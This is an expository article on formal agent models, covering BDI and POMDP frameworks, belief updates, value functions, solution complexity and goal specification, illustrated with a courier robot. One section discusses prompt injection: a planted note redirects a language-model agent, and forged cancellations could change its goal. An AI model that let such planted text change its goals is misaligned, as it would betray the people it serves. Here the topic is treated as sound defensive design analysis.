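# Formal models of AI agents with goals, beliefs and goal revision

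## The parts of a formal agent model

A formal agent model is a mathematical description of a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. The system can be a warehouse robot, a program that trades shares, or an assistant built on a language model. The model specifies what the agent can observe, what it believes, what it is trying to achieve, how it chooses its actions and, in some versions, when its goals change. Two research traditions supply most of the mathematics. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) theory represents an agent's beliefs, goals and commitments separately, usually in logic. The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes a decision problem using probabilities and rewards.

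Both traditions need the same few terms. A *state* is a complete description of the agent's environment at one moment, and the agent usually cannot see it. An *observation* is what the agent receives from the environment at one step; it may be partial or wrong. The agent's *history* is the sequence of its past actions and observations. The agent's *belief state* is its summary of what it takes to be true, either a probability distribution over states or a set of sentences. A *goal* is a condition the agent is trying to bring about or keep, or a quantity it is trying to increase. An *intention* is a goal the agent has committed to pursuing, and a *plan* is a sequence or tree of actions meant to achieve an intention.

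Consider a courier robot in a corridor with a parcel. The recipient is initially equally likely to be in room A or room B. Each time the robot queries a badge reader, it indicates one of the rooms. The reader is right 80% of the time, and an error in one reading does not make an error in the next more likely. The sender may cancel the order at any point before the handover.

### The loop

At each step the agent receives an observation, updates its beliefs, revises its goals if it has reason to, and chooses an action. The action changes the environment, which then produces a new observation. Each part of this cycle is a function. In the table below, s, a, b and g stand for the old state, action, belief state and goals, a prime marks the new value, and o is the new observation.

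| Part | Function | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the world | T(s, a, s′) | state and action | a probability for each next state |
| Observing | O(s′, a, o) | new state and the action that led to it | a probability for each observation |
| Updating beliefs | b′ = SE(b, a, o) | old belief state, last action, new observation | new belief state |
| Revising goals | g′ = ρ(g, b′, o) | present goals, new belief state, new observation | the goals the agent holds next |
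| Choosing an action | a′ = π(b′, g′) | belief state and goals | next action |

The first two functions describe the environment, and the other three make up the agent. The agent's *internal state* is everything it carries from one step to the next, including beliefs, goals and memory. The function π is its *policy*, and ρ is its *goal-revision rule*. A policy can also assign probabilities to actions, or depend directly on the whole history.

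An agent could skip the belief update and react only to its latest observation. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) explains that this works badly because a robot lost in an office building, for example, would do the same thing in every place that looks the same. The courier would treat its fifth badge reading as if it were the first, even if the previous four had all named the opposite room.

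BDI agents split the process into more steps. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes the usual cycle. A belief revision function takes the new percepts and existing beliefs and returns updated beliefs. An option generation function takes those beliefs and the agent's present intentions and returns desires, the conditions the agent wants to bring about. A filtering function then keeps the desires that look achievable and turns them into intentions, which determine the agent's plans and therefore its actions. Desires may conflict, but the intentions an agent adopts must be consistent. The courier can want both to deliver its parcel and to recharge, but it can intend only one of them for the next five minutes. Its *commitment strategy* determines how readily it drops that intention.

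### The courier as a POMDP

Kaelbling and colleagues define a POMDP as a tuple of six parts and introduce the discount factor, γ, separately. With γ included, the tuple is (S, A, T, R, Ω, O, γ). In the courier's problem, the parts are as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning | For the courier |
|---|---|---|
| S | the set of states | recipient in A or B, order live or cancelled (four combinations), plus "finished" |
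| A | the set of actions | query the badge reader; deliver to A; deliver to B; return the parcel |
| T | transition probabilities | a query leaves the recipient's room as it was, and turns a live order into a cancelled one with small probability c; every other action leads to "finished" |
| R | the reward for each action in each state | −1 for a query; +10 for delivering a live order to the right room; −20 for the wrong room or a cancelled order; 0 for returning the parcel, and 0 once finished |
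| Ω | the set of observations | a room name together with the order's status; a blank once finished |
| O | observation probabilities | after a query, the right room with probability 0.8 and the wrong one with 0.2; the status is always correct |
| γ | the discount factor | 1 |

The agent should maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t. A γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less and keeps the total finite when the agent runs forever. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that discounting has the same effect as ending the run with probability 1 − γ after each step. The courier's job is short, so it can do without discounting. "Markov" refers to the assumption, built into T and R, that the reward and the probability of each next state depend only on the present state and action.

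The model also includes a starting belief. The textbook section *Partially Observable Decision Processes*, in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, lists the probability distribution over initial states as part of the POMDP. For the courier, this distribution assigns probability one half to "recipient in A, order live" and one half to "recipient in B, order live".

The reward values here are arbitrary, but the problem has a standard structure. In the tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Listening has a reward of -1 and gives the right answer 85% of the time. Opening the correct door has a reward of +10, and opening the tiger's door has a reward of -100. In both problems, each observation carries a penalty, and the agent must decide how much evidence to gather before it does something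 it cannot undo. The POMDP has no special category for actions that gather information, so querying the reader and delivering the parcel differ only in how they affect what the robot will know and the reward it will receive.

The tuple also has no ρ. The reward function never changes, so the model can represent a cancellation only as a fact about the state that makes delivery a bad choice.

The tuple also assumes that the agent knows every element of the problem except the current state. Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, separates the POMDP from problems in which the decision maker does not know, say, the transition probabilities. The courier knows exactly how unreliable the badge reader is, but not where the recipient is. A real robot would probably not know the reader's exact error rate.

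### Where the two traditions come from

BDI grew out of the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention. Bratman concluded that people form intentions and plans because doing so focuses their reasoning, as Martha Pollack recounts in her contribution to Georgeff, Pell and colleagues, *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned this idea into a design for artificial agents. The design starts from the premise that thinking takes time and the world changes while the agent thinks. An agent that has planned to attend a meeting can spend its effort on how to get there, ignore options that would make it miss the meeting, and plan the rest of the day on the assumption that it will be present. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff later gave beliefs, goals and intentions a precise logical meaning, and programmers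 built systems around the same three components, including one that diagnosed faults on the space shuttle.

The POMDP came out of operations research and stochastic control, the control of systems subject to chance. Monahan credits Drake, whose thesis dates from 1962, with the first explicit model. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, and Aoki, at about the same time, formulated the problem for control engineering. Sondik then produced the first practical algorithms for it. Early applications included deciding when to replace a machine whose internal wear can't be seen. Monahan explains the idea with a frog that jumps between lily pads. In an ordinary Markov decision process the frog always knows which pad it is on, and in a POMDP fog covers the pond. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling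 and Littman, 1994) later presented the model to artificial intelligence researchers as a formal basis for planning problems they already cared about.

Many of the differences between the two formalisms come from their origins. Bratman and his colleagues treat the time and computation that deliberation takes as the central problem, and use intentions to reduce them. A POMDP first defines the best possible behaviour, and algorithm designers must then deal with the computation needed to find it.

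### Language-model agents in the same terms

A language-model agent is a large language model running in a loop, with a memory and a set of tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. The older vocabulary of beliefs, desires and intentions carries over fairly easily. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, maps beliefs to the agent's memory and its record of the world, desires to goals and constraints, and intentions to active plans and queued tool calls. In his scheme, the language model may propose beliefs and draft plans, while the surrounding software controls which of them the agent adopts, monitors and revises.

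Ian Foster, a computer scientist at Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago, published a more compact definition in October 2026. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, characterises an agent by a tuple (G, Π, M, E):

- G is a goal specification, which may be incomplete and may evolve.
- Π is a policy generator, which works out courses of action from goals, observations, memory and the available capabilities. It can return a single action, a plan, a conditional policy or a revised subgoal.
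- M is memory that persists across interactions and influences later behaviour.
- E is the environment interface: the actions available to the agent and the observations it can receive.

Π is one level above the loop's policy π. In discussing safety, Foster treats Π as producing, and possibly repeatedly revising, a policy that maps histories to actions, because a language-model agent is not given a complete model of its task. E lists actions and observations, as A and Ω do, but the tuple has no counterpart to T or O, so the agent has to find out while acting what a tool does and whether it can undo the result.

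The definition is deliberately narrow. It excludes language models without memory and any program that follows a policy fixed in advance. On that reading, a courier that looks up each move in a precomputed POMDP solution is not an agent. Foster acknowledges, however, that classical AI has long used "agent" for anything that perceives and acts.

Foster offers the tuple as a "conceptual decomposition, not a formal computational model". He deliberately leaves open the exact inputs and outputs of Π, how to represent observations and histories, and what it means for an agent to satisfy a goal. He regards a rigorous account of the way an agent's policies and histories relate to its budgets and constraints as a major research problem that remains to be solved. Several of these questions already have answers in the older formalisms when the agent's problem is small and fully specified, but not when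 its goal is a paragraph of English.

Even so, Foster's tuple includes the goal, which some descriptions of the same systems leave out. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya's (2026) survey of language-model agents, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, defines the agent system as ⟨S, O, M, T, π⟩, where S is a state space, O an observation space, M a memory space, T a space of actions or tools (not transitions, as in the POMDP), and π a policy. The survey places the agent inside a POMDP, yet the tuple contains neither a reward function nor a goal. In the survey's equations, a perception function first produces the observation. A memory function then combines the old memory, the new observation, the previous reasoning trace and the feedback from the last action into a new memory. The language model next generates a reasoning trace (a thought or plan), and the policy selects an action given that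 trace and the memory.

Memory is the only place left for the goal, which is presumably stored there as text in the prompt. The memory function rewrites the whole memory with each observation, so any observation could in principle rewrite the goal, and the notation has no way to state a rule against this. The survey also gives a component-level tuple with an entry for "profiling", meaning the identity and role that a system prompt assigns, but a role is at best a rough substitute for a goal. Following Ricci and colleagues, Agiollo and Omicini object, mainly on software engineering grounds, that current agent frameworks treat concepts such as belief, goal and intention as unnecessary. The lack of a goal entry makes their objection more pressing, because nobody can check a goal for unwanted changes if the model has no defined place for it.

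### Changing a belief, a plan or a goal

Foster lists several questions that conventional software abstractions leave unanswered, including whether an observation may change an agent's goal or only its beliefs about how to achieve that goal. Answering this for the courier requires distinguishing three kinds of change that can look alike to an outside observer.

Suppose the badge reader indicates room B. The courier's belief state shifts from even odds towards B, but its goal is still for the recipient to have the parcel.

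Suppose the courier has chosen a route to room B and finds the corridor blocked. This new belief makes it drop the route, but it looks for another because it still has its goal. More generally, Bratman and colleagues say that an agent gives up a plan it no longer believes it can carry out, and may start deliberating again if the end or desire behind the plan remains. Georgeff makes the same point with the example of a traveller who misses a train and recovers by remembering the destination. Conventional software runs each routine with no record of why it is running, so it cannot recover unless a programmer has foreseen that exact failure.

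A cancellation, by contrast, changes the courier's goal from delivering the parcel to returning it to the sender, so the courier no longer tries any route to the recipient. One way to tell a change of goal from the other two is to hold the agent's beliefs fixed and check how it ranks the possible outcomes. "Recipient has the parcel" stays at the top of the courier's ranking when a corridor is blocked, but not when the delivery is cancelled.

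However, the result of the test depends on how the designer wrote the goal. If the courier's goal was always to do whatever the sender currently wants, the cancellation changes only its belief about what the sender wants. The POMDP version above works this way. The order's status is part of the state, the reward function never changes, and the robot turns round at the same moment as the BDI robot. Whether a goal change can always be rewritten as a belief change is a separate mathematical question.

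The choice of description makes no practical difference for an honest cancellation, but it matters when someone other than the sender wants to redirect the robot. For example, a note taped to the door of room B might read, "Parcels for this room now go to the loading dock." If the courier runs on a language model, it reads the note with the same machinery that reads its orders. Foster calls this control-data ambiguity. Its best-known form is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants text that an agent then follows as though its user had written it. He argues that the underlying question will outlast any particular attack: which observations have the authority to change an agent's goals, plans, beliefs or choice of action?

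In the loop, that question concerns the goal-revision rule ρ, which takes the observation as an input. A designer can require that ρ(g, b′, o) = g for every observation except a cancellation from the sender. The note on the door may then change what the courier believes about room B, and perhaps its route, but not its goal. Foster similarly recommends that system interfaces separate the channels that may shape an agent's goals and plans from those that only supply data. The weak point of the requirement is that the courier has to work out who sent a message, and it can be wrong about that just as it can be wrong about the room. A good enough forged cancellation would therefore still change the goal by creating a false belief.

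## Beliefs as probabilities, and policies that act on them

The courier robot's badge reader is wrong one time in five, so the robot cannot be sure where the recipient is from a single reading. It can instead keep a probability for each state and update it after every reading. The function SE in the loop computes the update using only the POMDP's transition and observation probabilities.

### Updating a belief

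Let b(s) be the probability the agent gives to state s before it acts. It then takes action a and receives observation o. Because the action may have changed the state, the agent first predicts. For each earlier state s, it multiplies the chance of having been in s by the chance of moving from s to s′, and it adds up the results:

p(s′) = Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

Next it weights each prediction by the probability of the observation in that state, which gives O(s′, a, o) p(s′). These weights rarely add up to 1. Their sum is Pr(o | b, a), the probability the agent would have given the observation beforehand. Dividing by that sum turns the weights back into probabilities:

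b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) p(s′) / Pr(o | b, a)

This is Bayes' rule with the prediction as the starting point. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate it with a robot in a row of four cells, the third of which is the goal. The robot recognises the goal, but the other three cells look alike. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot west, and a robot that hits a wall stays put. The robot is equally likely to start in any of the three ordinary cells. It moves east and does not see the goal. The prediction step gives the four cells probabilities of 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3. Not seeing the goal rules out the third cell, and dividing the other probabilities by their sum, 0.667, gives 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After another move east without seeing the goal, the robot assigns a probability of 0.74 to being in the fourth cell.

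The courier's case is simpler because a query does not move the recipient. We assume for now that nobody cancels the order (c = 0). If the first reading is A, the weights are 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 for room A and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for room B, which normalise to 0.8 and 0.2. A second A gives weights of 0.64 and 0.04, and the belief in A rises to 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94. If the second reading is B, both weights are 0.16 and the courier returns to even odds. Each A multiplies the odds on room A by four and each B divides them by four, so the belief depends only on the number of A readings minus the number of B readings.

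Cancellations add little difficulty because the order's status is correct in each reading. The prediction step moves a share c of the probability to the cancelled states, and the weighting step then eliminates either all the live states or all the cancelled ones.

### Why the belief can stand in for the history

The courier's belief is the same after the readings A, B, A, A as after A, A, and the same action is best in both cases. This is because, under the Markov assumption, any plan has the same expected reward after two histories that lead to the same probabilities over present states. The next belief also depends only on the present belief, the action and the new observation, so the agent never has to go back to the raw record. Statisticians call such a summary of the history a *sufficient statistic*. Dixon (2026), in *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems*, states as a theorem that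 some optimal policy depends on the history only through the current belief.

An agent that kept only the most likely state would lose information it needs to choose an action. Room A is the more likely room after either one or two readings of A, but the courier should read again after one and deliver after two, as the calculation below shows.

The theorem also assumes that T, O and the starting belief are correct. If the reader were really wrong 35% of the time, the courier's 0.94 would be too high. The courier's history would contain evidence of this, because the readings would disagree more often than expected, but the belief over rooms does not record how often they disagreed.

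When the belief is a sufficient summary, the POMDP becomes an ordinary Markov decision process whose states are beliefs. The agent always knows its own belief, even when it doesn't know the state of the world. The reward for an action is the average of its rewards in the states the agent might be in, weighted by their probabilities, R(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a). Kaelbling and colleagues note that, oddly, the agent seems to earn reward merely for believing that things are going well. They answer that a correct model makes the beliefs match the true probabilities, so the averages are the rewards the agent should expect.

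The best achievable value from a belief then satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

V(b) = maxₐ [ R(b, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) V(SE(b, a, o)) ]

For each action, the agent takes the immediate expected reward and adds the value of the belief it would hold after each possible observation, weighted by the chance of that observation. It then picks the action with the largest total. When only t steps remain, the left side becomes Vₜ and the right side uses Vₜ₋₁, so the values can be worked out backwards from the last step.

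### The shape of the value function

There are infinitely many beliefs, so no computer can calculate V separately for each one. But Vₜ has a simple shape. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) credits Sondik with the result that the value function stays piecewise linear and convex after any finite number of updates.

The explanation uses *policy trees*, each of which fixes a first action, then a next action for each possible observation, and so on for t steps. A tree has an expected reward in each state, and its value at a belief is the average of those rewards weighted by the belief. This value is a linear function of the belief, so its graph is a straight line when there are two states and a flat surface when there are more. The agent follows the tree with the highest value at its belief, so Vₜ is the upper edge of a finite set of these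 lines or surfaces and is therefore convex.

Let x be the courier's probability that the recipient is in room A. With one step left, delivering to A is worth 10x − 20(1 − x) = 30x − 20, delivering to B is worth 10 − 30x, and returning the parcel is worth 0. V₁ therefore has three pieces: the courier delivers to B when x is below 1/3, delivers to A when x is above 2/3, and otherwise returns the parcel. With two steps left, it can read once and deliver to the room the reading indicates, which is worth −1 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 3 whichever room the recipient is in. When x is between 2/3 and 5/6, a more cautious tree does better. The courier reads, delivers to A if the reading is A, and otherwise returns the parcel, which is worth 12x − 5. V₂ therefore has five pieces: the two immediate deliveries, the tree that always follows the reading, the cautious tree, and the cautious tree's mirror image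 for room B.

Convexity reflects the value of information. At even odds with one step left, the courier can do no better than 0. A reading would raise its probability for one of the two rooms to 0.8, and delivery would then be worth 4. The courier should therefore accept a reduction in reward of up to 4 for a reading, and this one reduces it by only 1.

The difficulty is the number of trees. If n trees were useful with t − 1 steps left, the simplest algorithm builds |A| × n^|Ω| candidates for t steps and discards those that are not best at any belief. For the courier with a live order and two possible readings, that is 4 × 3² = 36 candidates, of which five survive. With ten possible readings, it would be 4 × 3¹⁰, or about 236,000. Kaelbling and colleagues developed a "witness" algorithm that avoids building the full list. It looks for a belief at which the trees found so far achieve less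 than the true value, adds the best tree for that belief, and stops when no such belief remains.

With no limit on the number of steps, the value function is still convex but may have infinitely many pieces. If γ is below 1, the value function for a long enough finite horizon approximates it to any desired accuracy.

### When the courier should stop reading

The courier has no step limit and no discounting, but its problem is small enough to solve by hand. Its belief depends only on the lead, so it needs one value for each lead. Suppose it delivers as soon as one room is two readings ahead. Delivery is then worth 30 × 0.941 − 20 = 8.24. Let v₀ be the value at even odds and v₁ the value when one room leads by one reading. From even odds, any reading produces a lead of one, so

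v₀ = −1 + v₁

From a lead of one, the next reading agrees with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 and otherwise cancels the lead, so

v₁ = −1 + 0.68 × 8.24 + 0.32 v₀

Solving these gives v₁ ≈ 6.29 and v₀ ≈ 5.29. The next table compares delivering with reading again, assuming the courier acts optimally afterwards.

| Lead | Belief in the leading room | Deliver now | Read again |
|---|---|---|---|
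| 0 | 0.50 | −5.00 | 5.29 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 4.00 | 6.29 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 8.24 | 7.78 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 9.54 | 8.54 |

Reading again has the higher expected value at leads of zero and one, and delivering has the higher expected value at leads of two or more. At a lead of three or more, one further reading cannot change where the parcel goes, so it only loses 1. The rule is optimal because the values satisfy the Bellman equation at every lead and the courier cannot gain by putting off delivery forever, since the total penalty for reading would grow without limit and a delivery never earns more than 10. On average, the courier takes about 2.9 readings and picks the right room 16 times out of 17.

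If each query carries a 1% chance that the sender cancels, the value at even odds falls only slightly, to about 5.10. The rule stays the same until that chance reaches roughly 20%.

The reader's accuracy matters more. Kaelbling and colleagues found the same rule in the tiger problem, which is to keep listening until one side has been heard two more times than the other. When they cut the accuracy of listening from 85% to 65%, the required lead rose to five. But the courier can give up, so with a 65% accurate reader and even starting odds, it should return the parcel without taking any readings.

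### Limits on solving POMDPs

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, showed that finding an optimal policy over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete when the agent observes the state only partially. This means that the task is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. Computer scientists expect that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it. When the agent observes the state fully, the same task takes only polynomial time.

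Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that there is most likely no way to run an optimal policy with polynomial time and memory, even after unlimited computation in advance. A manufacturer therefore probably could not, in general, solve a POMDP beforehand and load the answer into a robot with limited computing power. Settling for a good policy does not help much either, at least if the designer wants a guarantee. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several versions of the problem, polynomial-time algorithms that always come within a constant factor or a constant amount of the optimum either do not exist or are unlikely to exist.

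Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that, when the agent acts without a time limit, no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether some policy achieves a given value. This holds with or without discounting. With discounting, the best value can still be approximated, but for undiscounted objectives their result rules out approximation too. *Computing the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the result in which no algorithm can tell in general whether the best chance of reaching a target is above 2/3 or below 1/3.

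These are worst-case results, and many useful problems are easier. Fijalkow and colleagues identify a large class in which an algorithm can approximate the best chance of reaching a target to any precision. The condition is that an agent that knew the present state would also know the next one after seeing the observation. The agent may not know the state at first, but once it does, it can always keep track of it. The tiger problem meets the condition, and so does the courier's, because the recipient stays put and the reading always gives the order's true status. If the recipient could move between the rooms unseen, the courier's problem would fall outside the class. The bound on the algorithm's running time is enormous, a tower of three exponentials, so for now the result is more theoretical than practical.

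### Policies with a cheaper memory

An agent does not have to carry the exact belief. Wilson (2025), in *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions*, describes a policy over internal states by two functions, one that chooses an action from the memory m and one that updates the memory:

a = π(m),  m′ = U(m, a, o)

If m is the full history, U appends the latest action and observation. If m is the belief, U is SE. Designers can also choose a much smaller m.

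A *finite-state controller* has a fixed number of memory states. The courier needs six: "level", "A ahead by one", "B ahead by one", "deliver to A", "deliver to B" and "return the parcel". Each reading moves the controller from one state to another, and it never computes a probability while running. For a courier that starts at even odds, the controller performs as well as a policy that tracks the exact belief. Kaelbling and colleagues automatically extract such controllers from a solved POMDP when the solution has a finite form, but they warn that nobody can bound the controller's size in advance from the size of the problem.

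Limiting the size of the policy makes the search somewhat easier in theory. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places the problem of finding the best small policy in a class called NP^PP, which lies within PSPACE but is still far beyond what anyone expects to compute in polynomial time. Fijalkow and colleagues point out that a policy with enough finite memory can always come as close as desired to the best chance of reaching a target. But no algorithm can approximate that chance in general, so none can calculate how much memory is enough.

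The choice of what to remember can matter as much as the amount. Suppose the courier remembers only its last two readings and delivers when they agree. After the readings A, B, B, it would deliver to room B, although its belief in B should be only 0.8. This policy is right 91% of the time and is worth about 4.86, compared with 5.29 for the controller that counts the lead.

All these designs require someone to know T and O. *Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability Guided by Learned Environment Models* (Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues, 2022) considers agents that must learn by trial and error without them. Such agents often use a recurrent neural network, which carries a list of numbers from step to step and learns from experience how each observation should change them. Others get a fixed window of recent observations. Muškardin and colleagues instead fit a small probabilistic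 automaton to the agent's past runs, track which state the automaton is in, and give that state to the learner as an extra observation. An engineer can draw and inspect this automaton. The numbers inside a recurrent network may work just as well as a belief, but they have no labels showing which one, if any, is the probability that the recipient is in room A.

### Written beliefs in language-model agents

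Most language-model agents keep their history as text and have to work out the current situation from it at every step. *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) tested an alternative called PoS, for "Progression of States", in which the agent maintains a written belief state. This has four parts: a description of the world, the goal, a list of things the agent still needs to find out, and a list of things it still needs to bring about. The description consists of entities, their states and the relations between them, with a source and a confidence score for each state and relation.

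At each step the model picks one open item from the lists, acts on it, and uses the result to draft a new belief state. A checker called the Belief Sentinel, which runs on the same language model, then looks for conflicts with the evidence and for contradictions within the draft, such as a microwave recorded as both open and closed. The agent revises the draft in response before adopting it.

A consistent belief state can still lead nowhere. Luo and colleagues use the term *belief trapping* for an agent that keeps acting without making meaningful progress. They detect it over the last eight updates with a health score:

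H = 1 − P × max(S, R)

P is the share of the items open at the start of that window that stayed open throughout. S is the share of updates that made no progress, and R measures how often the relevant part of the belief repeats. The system calculates the score separately for things to find out and things to bring about, and uses the lower result. If every item stayed open and six of the eight updates made no progress, H is 0.25, which is just low enough to trigger the alarm. The system tells the agent to avoid the unproductive pattern and to look for new evidence or make a real change, depending on which kind of item is stuck. In one case, an agent kept searching logs without finding out whether a slow service was waiting for its database or was slowed by its own processing. After the alarm, it eventually checked processor activity, revised its belief and submitted the correct diagnosis.

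An exact POMDP policy does not need such an alarm because it is computed by weighing the penalty for each further reading against the expected benefit, a calculation that a language model following written notes never makes.

Luo and colleagues compared PoS with five other ways of handling context, including giving the model its full history. The table shows the percentage of cases solved by the strongest of the five, then by PoS.

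| Benchmark | Cases | Qwen3.7-Plus | Kimi-K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 134 | 72.4 → 88.8 | 91.8 → 94.0 | 95.5 → 97.0 |
| LOCA-Bench (office and data tasks with software tools) | 525 | 52.6 → 56.4 | 70.9 → 74.3 | 65.9 → 70.9 |
| RCA-100 (diagnosing software failures) | 103 | 28.2 → 38.8 | 41.7 → 51.5 | 40.8 → 49.5 |
| ClinDiag (diagnosing patients) | 604 | 41.9 → 45.0 | 51.8 → 54.8 | 46.9 → 52.2 |

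PoS came first in all twelve comparisons, although some margins were small. On ALFWorld with GLM-5.3, it led by two tasks. Writing the belief down does not seem to be enough by itself. Without the consistency check, Qwen3.7-Plus fell to 73.9% on ALFWorld, barely above the strongest alternative, and to 44.6% on LOCA-Bench, well below the strongest alternative there. Removing the trapping alarm and the recovery step also lowered every score.

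On RCA-100 with Qwen3.7-Plus, the method used about 1.8 million tokens per case, five times as many as the full-history agent. The methods had equal limits on actions in the environment but not on tokens, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation.

Luo and colleagues say their belief state follows the POMDP formulation, but unlike the probabilities in a distribution, its confidence scores are independent of one another and do not have to add up to 1. A courier using PoS could record 0.8 for "recipient in room A" and 0.6 for "recipient in room B", and neither score would have to come down unless the checker objected. Separate scores also cannot express how uncertain facts depend on each other. No formula determines how far a score should move. Two readings of A should raise the courier's confidence in room A to 0.94, but the language model might write 0.85 or 0.99, or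 count the same reading twice.

The text is also not a sufficient statistic, because the model selects details for relevance and may drop one that later matters. But it does contain the goal and the unfinished work, which a probability distribution over states does not. In the notation of Luo and colleagues, the goal has no time index, so a belief update cannot rewrite it, at least in the formalism. In Wilson's terms, the whole text is an internal state, and its descriptions of the world are closer to a set of sentences than to a distribution.

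The consistency check does not measure how good the confidence scores are, so Dixon proposes testing an agent's stated probabilities against what happens. One of his measures, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcome, counting 1 for the true state and 0 for the others, so lower is better. After one badge reading, a courier that states a probability of 0.8 has an expected score of 0.32, while an overconfident one that states 0.99 has an expected score of 0.39, even though both beliefs are consistent.

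Dixon's agent is a language model that reads market and economic information and assigns probabilities to a fixed list of market conditions. The probabilities add up to 1, but the agent kept giving a high probability to "Crisis" while markets were fairly calm. Dixon suspects that the list is the cause. The agent may have counted several other kinds of uncertainty as "Crisis" because the list had no better category for them.

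## Ways to specify a goal

The courier waits for a lead of two readings because of the numbers in its reward function. A designer could write the task in other forms, some of which would make the courier behave differently. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare these forms to languages. The numbers in a reward function are its syntax, and its meaning is the ranking of behaviours that the numbers produce. Multiplying all the courier's rewards by ten therefore leaves its goal unchanged. Languages for goals differ in which rankings they can express.

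### The courier's task in five forms

The courier's POMDP merges every ending into one state, "finished", because it attaches rewards to actions. The other forms need a separate name for each ending. *Delivered* means the recipient has the parcel and the order was live. *Misdelivered* means the parcel went to the wrong room or went out after a cancellation. *Returned* means the parcel went back to the sender.

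| Form | What the designer writes | The courier's task |
|---|---|---|
| Target states | a set of states to reach | {delivered} |
| Reward function | a number for each state and action | +10, −20, −1 and 0, as before |
| Utility function | a number for each whole course of events | 10, −20 or 0 for the ending, minus the number of readings |
| Temporal-logic formula | a condition on the whole course of events | □¬misdelivered ∧ ◇(delivered ∨ (cancelled ∧ returned)) |
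| Preferred distribution | a probability for each outcome, higher for better ones | delivered 0.99995, returned 0.00005, misdelivered about 10⁻¹³ |

The symbols in the fourth row belong to linear temporal logic (LTL), where □ means "always" and ◇ means "at some point". The courier must never misdeliver, and at some point it must either deliver the parcel or, if the sender has cancelled, return it.

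A set of target states leaves out the penalty for reading. If nobody ever cancels, a courier that only maximizes its chance of reaching *delivered* has no best policy, because waiting for a larger lead always improves the odds. It is right 16 times out of 17 if it waits for a lead of two, and 64 times out of 65 if it waits for a lead of three. The formula has a similar problem, since each course of events either satisfies it or does not. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that, when neither the environment nor the policies involve chance, an LTL formula can only sort policies into two classes, so it cannot rank three policies from best to worst.

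A utility function can score patterns that a reward function misses. For example, it could give 10 for a delivery after at most three readings and 0 for a delivery after more, although the courier's state does not count readings. Adding the same constant to the utility of every course of events changes no decision, but adding 1 to the reward for every action would cancel the penalty for reading, and the courier would have no reason to stop.

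The preferred distribution comes from *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts so as to receive the observations it prefers. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) converts a preferred distribution g into a utility by summing log g(x) over the observations x in a course of events. Conversely, a utility u gives a g proportional to e^u, which turns the courier's 10, 0 and −20 into the probabilities in the table. The tiny probability for *misdelivered* measures how bad that outcome is, not how often it will happen.

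Active inference also rewards an agent directly for the information it expects to gain. An ordinary utility maximizer values information only because it leads to better decisions later, and Levine describes the bonus as a less computationally demanding substitute for that planning. But the bonus needs a weight. At even odds, a badge reading carries 0.19 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Suppose the courier looks only one step ahead and adds this amount, times a weight, to its reward. With a weight of 1 it returns the parcel at once, and with a weight of 10 it delivers after a single reading. With weights between about 40 and 204, it follows the optimal rule.

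*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) notes that the core theory does not specify this exchange rate. It also studies agents that must learn how their environment works. For these agents, the information-gain bonus shrinks too quickly with experience, so an agent that gives it a fixed weight can get stuck on a worse action. Taking the square root of the information gain fixes this, but with a fixed reward function the repaired agent has no better guarantee than established methods.

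### Achieving, maintaining and following a procedure

Some goals can be completed, such as the courier's goal of delivering a parcel, while others, such as keeping its battery charged, have no end point. *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) classifies the goal types used in agent programming by such differences. In the formulas below, B means "the agent believes".

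| Goal type | Formula | Example for the courier |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve | ◇φ | the recipient has the parcel |
| Maintain | □φ | the battery stays above 20% |
| Query | ◇(Bφ ∨ B¬φ) | the courier comes to a view on whether the recipient is in room A |
| Perform | ◇done(a) | the courier has completed its round of the building |

A formula by itself is only a specification. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues call it a goal when the agent has chosen to put effort into bringing it about. *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming* (Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff) later extended the framework to richer goals written directly in LTL.

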